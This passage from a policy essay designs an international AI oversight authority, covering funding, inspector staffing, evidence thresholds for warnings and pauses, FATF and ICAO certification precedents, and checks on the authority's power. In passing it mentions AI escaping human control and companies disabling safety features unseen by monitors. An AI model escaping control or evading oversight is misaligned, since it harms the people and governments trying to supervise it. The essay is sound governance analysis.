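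The accounting board is a better model than FINRA for an international body, because no single government supervises it. But the board only writes rules. Auditors check the accounts and are paid by the companies they audit, so the conflict of interest shifts to them. Gadinis wants a corps of auditors for AI too, but an authority would have to choose and pay them itself, or at least inspect their work.

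The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that only neutral sources outside the industry pay for writing safety standards, while AI companies fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. This would protect the definition of "safe" from the companies' influence better than it would protect the measurements, because whoever builds the testing equipment influences what it can detect.

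State funding is not automatically more independent, as the OPCW found when the United States did not pay its full dues. An AI authority that relied on developers could be even more exposed. Suppose it needs $160 million a year, about twice AISI's budget, and developers with combined revenue of $100 billion pay for it. The levy would be

$160 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.16%

of revenue, which they could easily afford. But a company with half of that revenue would provide half the budget, $80 million, and could threaten to stop. A legal duty to pay would remove most of that leverage. Members could collect the levy like a tax, pass it on without conditions and let the authority keep a year's budget in reserve. Company payments would then be as automatic as possible, and a home state that withheld them would break the treaty.

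### Pay and nationality

Hassabis argues for industry funding because the body needs enough money to attract first-rate engineers. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Fifty engineers at $130,000 each would cost the authority $6.5 million a year. At $500,000 each they would cost $25 million, nearly a third of AISI's budget, and at $3 million each, $150 million, almost twice that budget. The authority could perhaps match the lower end of industry pay but not the upper end. It might not have to, because some people already accept less money to work at public institutes or nonprofit evaluators.

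The choice between a UN body and an independent one affects how much the authority can pay its staff. The IAEA follows the UN's common pay scale, which is based on salaries in the best-paid national civil service, and no civil service pays as much as AI companies do. An authority outside the UN common system could set its own salaries, but member governments would then have to justify to taxpayers paying inspectors more than ministers.

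The OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, generally limits staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this for a brain drain that an AI body should avoid. Some turnover would be healthy because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, by their estimate, and an inspector's knowledge quickly becomes outdated. But everyone who leaves also returns to a small job market having seen several companies' secrets. Longer contracts would reduce departures, and the authority could keep paying former staff while a rule barred them from joining a developer.

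The authority could also manage with fewer top engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors only for routine visits to the most important sites or when something looks wrong. National institutes could lend specialists for particular tests. Borrowed staff are cheap and know the latest methods, but they may remain loyal to the government that sent them, as the UNSCOM weapons inspections in Iraq suggest. Hassabis would encourage a market of private auditing firms, which could pay higher salaries but would want to keep the developers as customers.

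Nationality complicates staffing because so many of the best-qualified people are American or Chinese. The 1987 missile treaty let each side send its own citizens as inspectors, because both wanted experts they trusted. In a body with many members, other countries would have little reason to trust an all-American team's report on an American developer. Adopting the OPCW's ban on inspectors from either country involved would solve that problem but exclude too many experts.

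Teams of mixed nationality are probably the best compromise. An American and a Chinese engineer could examine the same evidence under a team leader from a third country, and record any disagreement in the report. For the most sensitive material, such as training methods, the host country could insist on inspectors from countries without a competing developer.

Hosts will also want to reject particular inspectors. IAEA safeguards agreements let a state refuse inspectors the agency proposes, and in 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced ones. An AI treaty could limit each host to a fixed number of refusals a year, so that it could keep out someone it suspected of spying but not turn away one team after another.

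## What the authority could do with what it learns

After its inspectors report, the authority has to decide whom to tell and what to ask for. The inspectors might have found a model that can break into hospital networks, a developer that skipped the tests it described, or only an odd test score that nobody can explain yet. A confidential note to member governments would be enough for the odd score. A halt to training requires much stronger evidence, because a halt is expensive and the developer's rivals may keep training.

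### From a quiet warning to a halt

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost of a mistaken alarm | Cost of a missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform member governments | A credible report, even if nobody has confirmed it | Wasted staff time; less attention to the next report | A flaw stays open, as in Australia's Medicare portal for almost three months |
| Warn the public | A confirmed danger that people can do something about | Lost sales for the developer; needless fear | People go on using an unsafe system |
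| Convene states | A test result beyond a threshold that members set in advance | A wasted meeting | Governments first discuss the danger during a crisis |
| Refuse certification | Proof that a country's oversight falls short of the standard | Lost trade for the whole country, including its careful developers | Other countries buy unsafe models because they trust the certificate |
| Recommend a pause | Repeated tests by independent teams, and a plausible route to serious harm | Delay for developers that comply, and an advantage for those that don't | The model becomes more capable before anyone has made it safe |
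| Order a pause | The same, strong enough to survive an appeal, and a way to check that training has stopped | Delay for everyone, and lasting distrust of the authority | Possibly harm that nobody can reverse |

Some arithmetic shows why the more drastic responses need better evidence. Suppose the authority tests 50 models a year, of which one is truly dangerous. The test flags 90% of dangerous models but also, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. In an average year it produces 0.9 correct flags and 4.9 false ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

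0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.9) ≈ 16%

If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 62%. But an authority that acts only if both tests flag a model will miss a dangerous one 19% of the time instead of 10%.

Whether 16% is enough depends on what is at stake. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the harm that acting would prevent if the danger is real. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger, p, satisfies

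p ≥ C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a needless note to governments does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 20. The authority should then send a note once the probability that it is justified reaches about 5%, which takes one flag. If a needless pause does 50 units of harm and a justified one prevents 100, the authority should wait until the probability reaches 33%, which takes two flags. These figures are invented, but the formula explains much of the disagreement about pauses. Someone who thinks the model could cause human extinction might put the harm prevented by a justified pause at 10,000 units or more. The required probability then falls to 0.5% or lower, and a single flag from a mediocre test would justify a pause.

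The authority could convene states, as the Call for Control asked in September. The advantage is that nobody has to prove a model dangerous, only that it has crossed a threshold. Members would have to set that threshold beforehand, because a government whose own developer has just crossed it has a motive to dispute where it lies. A public warning is riskier because attackers would also learn about any unpatched flaw. The authority should usually tell the victims first, and the public once the victims have had time to fix the flaw.

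*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes what a pause would involve. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop training and fine-tuning it, and would not release it. The developer would also suspend work on similar models, restrict access to any already on the market and hold back related research. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same. Work would resume only after the ability had been analysed and safeguards were in place.

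Such a pause could be based on public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, or law. Alaga and Schuett worry that an agreement among developers could break antitrust law, since competitors who agree to stop work at the same time may look like a cartel. They suggest a third party could notify the developers instead. An international authority could do this and also check whether everyone had stopped. However, nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are already public.

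They leave open the hardest choice, which is how bad a result must be to trigger a pause. A low trigger would often interrupt research, while a high one might fail to stop work on a dangerous model. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. But the experts may have had very different capabilities in mind, so their agreement does little to settle where the trigger should be set.

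Security specialists who opposed the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos said it took the best tools away from defenders. If they were right, the shutdown suggests how much harm a mistaken restriction can do. An authority without the US government's power over exports would have to persuade others to act. Two existing international bodies have a long record of doing this.

### How a money-laundering list puts pressure on a country

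The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, but it can't fine a bank or arrest anybody. Its members send experts to evaluate one another. These mutual evaluations cover each country's laws and how well they work in practice, and the FATF uses the results directly in deciding which countries to list, according to FinIntegrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026). The current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and runs for about six years. A country has three years to correct its main deficiencies before the FATF may name it publicly, according to AMLP Forum's *FATFs fifth round procedures introduce a risk based time sensitive evaluation cycle*.

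The FATF keeps two lists. Its *grey list* (2026) covers countries that have promised to fix their deficiencies by agreed dates and accept closer monitoring in the meantime. Algeria and Namibia left it in June after completing their action plans, according to the FATF (2026). The blacklist covers countries with serious deficiencies, and the FATF asks its members to take extra precautions with them or even cut off business. Governments work hard to avoid the grey list even though it doesn't restrict transactions.

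They do so mainly because of banks. A small country's banks usually send and receive foreign payments through accounts at large international banks, known as correspondent banks. When the FATF lists the country, the large banks' compliance systems may raise its risk rating automatically. The large banks then check the country's payments more closely, cut its banks' credit lines or stop doing business with them. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. In her account, local banks that lose foreign business press their government to pass the laws the FATF wants.

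Researchers disagree about how much money a listed country loses. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund of 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, put the fall at 1.3% to 2.6%. Both compare quarterly flows with quarterly GDP, so for a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, the earlier estimate means a loss of $1.9 billion a quarter, and the later one between $325 million and $650 million.

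Some earlier studies found that blacklisting had little or inconsistent effect. Kudrle examined 38 tax havens and saw little systematic effect on their banks. Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but saw no consistent change in the payments those countries sent. *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) reruns the statistical models that seemed to confirm market enforcement and questions whether they confirm it.

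The effect of a listing is hard to isolate, partly because the FATF lists countries for having weak institutions, which also deter investors. Annual figures can hide a sharp drop that lasts a few months, and banks may start to withdraw during the evaluation, before any listing. Lagarda and Verastegui try to avoid these problems by comparing flows just before and just after the FATF publishes its decision, and they find a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. By design, the comparison leaves out whatever banks did earlier, so it probably understates the full effect of being evaluated and listed, but it is still the better evidence that the listing itself matters.

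The same study found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return after the FATF removes a country from the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. It also found that the losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies. If an AI authority listed a country by mistake, a later correction might not undo the damage, and the poorest members would probably suffer most.

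Compliance can also bring benefits. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, found that stronger rules against money laundering reduced trade between countries by 4% on average but raised foreign direct investment by 8%. Trade fell much less where a country's rules had become more like those of its partners. If the same pattern holds for AI, it would favour common standards.

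None of these studies measures whether listing reduces money laundering. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites FATF figures under which the share of countries in compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but acknowledges that the amount of laundering is hard to measure. A government can pass every recommended law and hire nobody to enforce them, so the FATF also assesses results, under eleven headings. An AI authority would likewise have to check whether a national institute had tested a model, not just whether the law required it to.

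Without new laws, a list of countries with poor AI oversight could go largely unnoticed. Banks take a FATF list seriously because their own regulators punish them for handling dirty money. A company that buys an AI model from a country with poor oversight faces no comparable penalty today, though insurers might charge it more.

### How aviation audits close routes

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits governments rather than airlines. It checks whether a country's regulator can license pilots, inspect aircraft and correct safety problems, and it can require the country to answer questions between audits. It publishes how far each country meets its standards. If its auditors doubt that a regulator can properly oversee the country's airlines or airports, ICAO may declare a "significant safety concern".

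The ICAO has to leave grounding planes to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's regulator does not. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if the rules they were issued under are at least as strict as the ICAO's.

In 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious gaps in Thailand's aviation oversight, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. That December, the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from starting new routes to the United States. ICAO lifted its concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025. As with the FATF's lists, members can keep restricting a country long after the international body is satisfied.

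Governments can also act without waiting for an audit. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner crashed shortly after take-off from there. Trager and colleagues note that other governments may follow such a decision, while the ICAO helps the country improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train staff there.

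The number of airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Trager and colleagues take this as a sign of the system's success, but aircraft and air traffic control also improved enormously, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed. Aviation does show that governments will act on a shared standard when they control access to something. They have less control over access to AI, because a user can reach a foreign model over the internet, while a plane has to land at an airport.

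### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues combine the two precedents. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, as the ICAO audits them, and other countries would press them to comply. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the common standards in law and show that it can enforce them. The standards might require licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10^24 operations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre.

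Members would refuse to import AI products from countries without a certificate. The ban would include any product with uncertified AI in its supply chain, which could cover a translation service that runs on a foreign model. Members could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. In the stricter version, a country must write these bans into its law to be certified. Governments would then need political will to avoid punishing a violation, whereas they normally need it to punish one.

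National regulators would examine the developers, which would keep trade secrets inside the home country. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organization to do the work. But a company that deceived its government would deceive the organization too.

Trade law could be an obstacle. Trager and colleagues believe that the World Trade Organization's exceptions for safety and national security allow such bans. A country that lost its certificate could still argue that the ban was disguised protectionism, or that a milder measure would have worked.

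### When a certified country stops reporting

Suppose a certified country has one frontier developer, which earns $10 billion a year, 60% of it in other member countries. The country's testing institute must send its results to the authority every three months. After a change of government, the institute stops sending them. Trager and colleagues set no timetable for such a case, so the timetable below is invented.

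1. **Day 1.** The results are overdue. The authority asks for them and gives the government 30 days to answer.
2. **Day 31.** The government replies that the results are now classified. The authority offers to send two examiners from neutral countries to read them at the institute. The government refuses.
3. **Day 60.** The authority informs all its members. It does not know whether the developer's newest model is dangerous, only that the country no longer meets the standard for reporting.
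4. **Day 75.** The board votes to publish a warning and sets a deadline of 90 days. Some foreign customers start looking for another supplier. The developer, like a bank in a grey-listed country, lobbies its own government to give way.
5. **Day 165.** The deadline passes and the certificate lapses. Members' import bans take effect, and the developer begins to lose sales worth $500 million a month. Members also stop exporting chips to the country.
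6. **Day 200.** One member, whose hospitals depend on the model, keeps buying it. In the milder version of the scheme, nothing happens to that member. In the stricter version, it puts its own certificate at risk.
7. **Day 300.** The government hands over the missing results. The authority checks them against the developer's records before it restores the certificate.

A ban on sales would reduce the developer's revenue at once, but a ban on new chips would take longer to have an effect because the developer would keep the chips it already has. If it had planned to double its computing power every year, a year without new chips would leave it with half of what it had planned, which is still enough to train another model. Sales could be slow to recover after the ban ended. If they came back only as far as capital does after the FATF delists a country, the developer would regain between $2.4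 billion and $4.2 billion of its $6 billion in annual sales to members.

The worst problem in this case is that other governments know nothing about the model for ten months, while the developer can use it freely at home. A treaty could shorten every step, but a country would then have less time to correct an honest mistake. One compromise is to halt new imports once the results are a month overdue, but not restrict existing customers until the board has decided.

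### A country that makes both the chips and the models

Certification would put the least pressure on the country that matters most, the United States. As with Belfield's chip agreement, an export ban would hurt American developers only if US allies such as Taiwan and the Netherlands cut off their parts of the supply chain. An import ban would cost the developers foreign sales, but it would also deprive members' banks and hospitals of models they use. China is in a weaker position on chips, but an import ban would do little against its open-weight models.

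Experience with money laundering is discouraging. In 2016 evaluators rated the United States non-compliant with FATF rules on identifying a company's real owners, but the FATF did not list it. In 2019 the European Commission drew up its own list, which included Saudi Arabia and four US territories, and EU governments unanimously rejected it. According to Lawfare's review of a book by Morse, the FATF's lists are useful to the United States because naming or sanctioning countries alone would be politically harder.

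Aviation is a more hopeful case. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU followed a day later. The United States, whose regulator had certified the plane and at first defended it, grounded it the day after that. Foreign governments could act first because airlines had other aircraft to fly and the bans covered one type of plane, not all American aviation. An AI authority could similarly refuse to approve a single model, which is a more believable threat than cutting off a whole country, as long as buyers have a good alternative.

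Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left the stricter scheme, the rest might abandon its mandatory bans, and the scheme might not survive. They suggest giving the leading AI countries reserved places on the board, as the IAEA does for countries with advanced nuclear technology. A seat would encourage them to join but wouldn't oblige them to stay. The United States and China would probably comply only while each wanted the other's reports enough to keep sending its own. Certification could work quite well on almost all other countries, particularly those that import chips and want to host large data centres.

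### Whether knowing early prevents a crisis

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that even complete access would be enough. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran, he argues that an authority needs access to the facts and a reputation for reporting them neutrally. He thinks the IAEA largely had both. Hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran's enrichment, but that did not prevent the bombing.

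His explanation is that the governments disagreed about more than facts. Iran seemed to think that nuclear weapons might make it safer, while Israel thought Iranian weapons would make Israel less safe. An inspector can't resolve that conflict by measuring uranium more accurately. Likewise, one government could see a rapid AI training programme as its best defence while another saw it as a threat, even if both had read the same report.

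Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. He expects an AI authority to keep track of the ten largest data centres but fail to track many of the next thousand. The authority might also never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down the company's automated research.

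The authority may also have very little time to act. Nuclear negotiators use the term "breakout time" for the period between deciding to build a weapon and having one. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran's at about a year. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI could take hours or less, though he says nobody knows.

Brundage's own views supply a reply to his argument. He supports an "IAEA for AI" because governments agree about many dangers, and almost nobody wants AI to escape human control or help terrorists make pathogens. Shared inspections to check compliance with a few basic rules could assure each government that its rivals were taking the same precautions. He also thinks it plausible that the 2015 agreement with Iran would have prevented the crisis had it survived. If so, Iran shows what can happen after governments abandon an agreement that gave them time, and it is weak evidence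 that the information was useless.

Early warning helps only if governments act on it soon enough, however. The IAEA's Board took about 15 months to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. The superintelligence agreement's designers estimate that, in that time, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a quarter. A developer with too little compute to train a dangerous model when the authority raised the alarm might well have enough by the time governments responded.

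The reply is therefore strongest if members agree on their first steps before they know whose developer is involved. A treaty could require them to meet within three days of a serious finding, repeat the test within two weeks and preserve the developer's logs in the meantime. These steps would help governments that wanted to avoid a confrontation but did not trust each other's account of the facts, though they would not stop a government set on one.

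### Keeping the authority's own power in check

An authority that could stop one company's training run and allow another's would help decide who leads in AI. It would hold information on the weaknesses of every frontier developer, and its warnings could quickly reduce a company's sales. Some critics would see the authority itself as a danger, especially if one government or a group of companies gained control of it.

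Trager and colleagues warn that governments might use the organization for political ends outside its mandate, or to learn frontier laboratories' secrets. They say governments are believed to have used the IAEA to learn secrets too. They want the board to include technical experts, civil society, and countries with and without frontier developers, so that no one group can easily steer the organization alone.

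A narrow mandate would do more than a balanced board to prevent misuse of the authority's powers. The treaty could list what the authority may request and forbid governments to use its files for tax, trade or military purposes. Staff could inform members and convene meetings on their own, but only the member states could refuse a certificate or order a pause, so the people who gather the evidence would not also judge it and impose the penalty. The disadvantage is that if a new kind of danger fell outside the list, the authority would have to wait for its members to amend the treaty.

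A developer or country also needs somewhere to appeal. Countries can take certain ICAO decisions to the International Court of Justice, as four Arab states did in a dispute about closing their airspace to Qatar. The court took about two years just to decide that the ICAO's council could hear the case. A frontier model would be obsolete by then. An AI treaty would need a standing panel that could suspend a decision within days, except when a danger could not wait. The panel would have to see the secret evidence to review the decision properly.

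Outside auditors should check how the authority uses its information. They could examine who opened which files, whether inspectors treated rival developers alike, and whether any government received more than its share. They should also count how many past warnings turned out to be wrong. Without that count, members can't know whether a flagged model has a 16% chance of being dangerous or a 60% chance.

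The last protection is the right to leave. A government that believes others have captured the authority can withdraw its developers, and that threat may keep the staff within their mandate. But a government planning something dangerous can use the same right. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea relied on that clause. For AI, a notice period of a year would be safer, with every duty to report in force throughout. The authority would then have to return or destroy the departing country's files, except for evidence of a violation, which the remaining members would need most.
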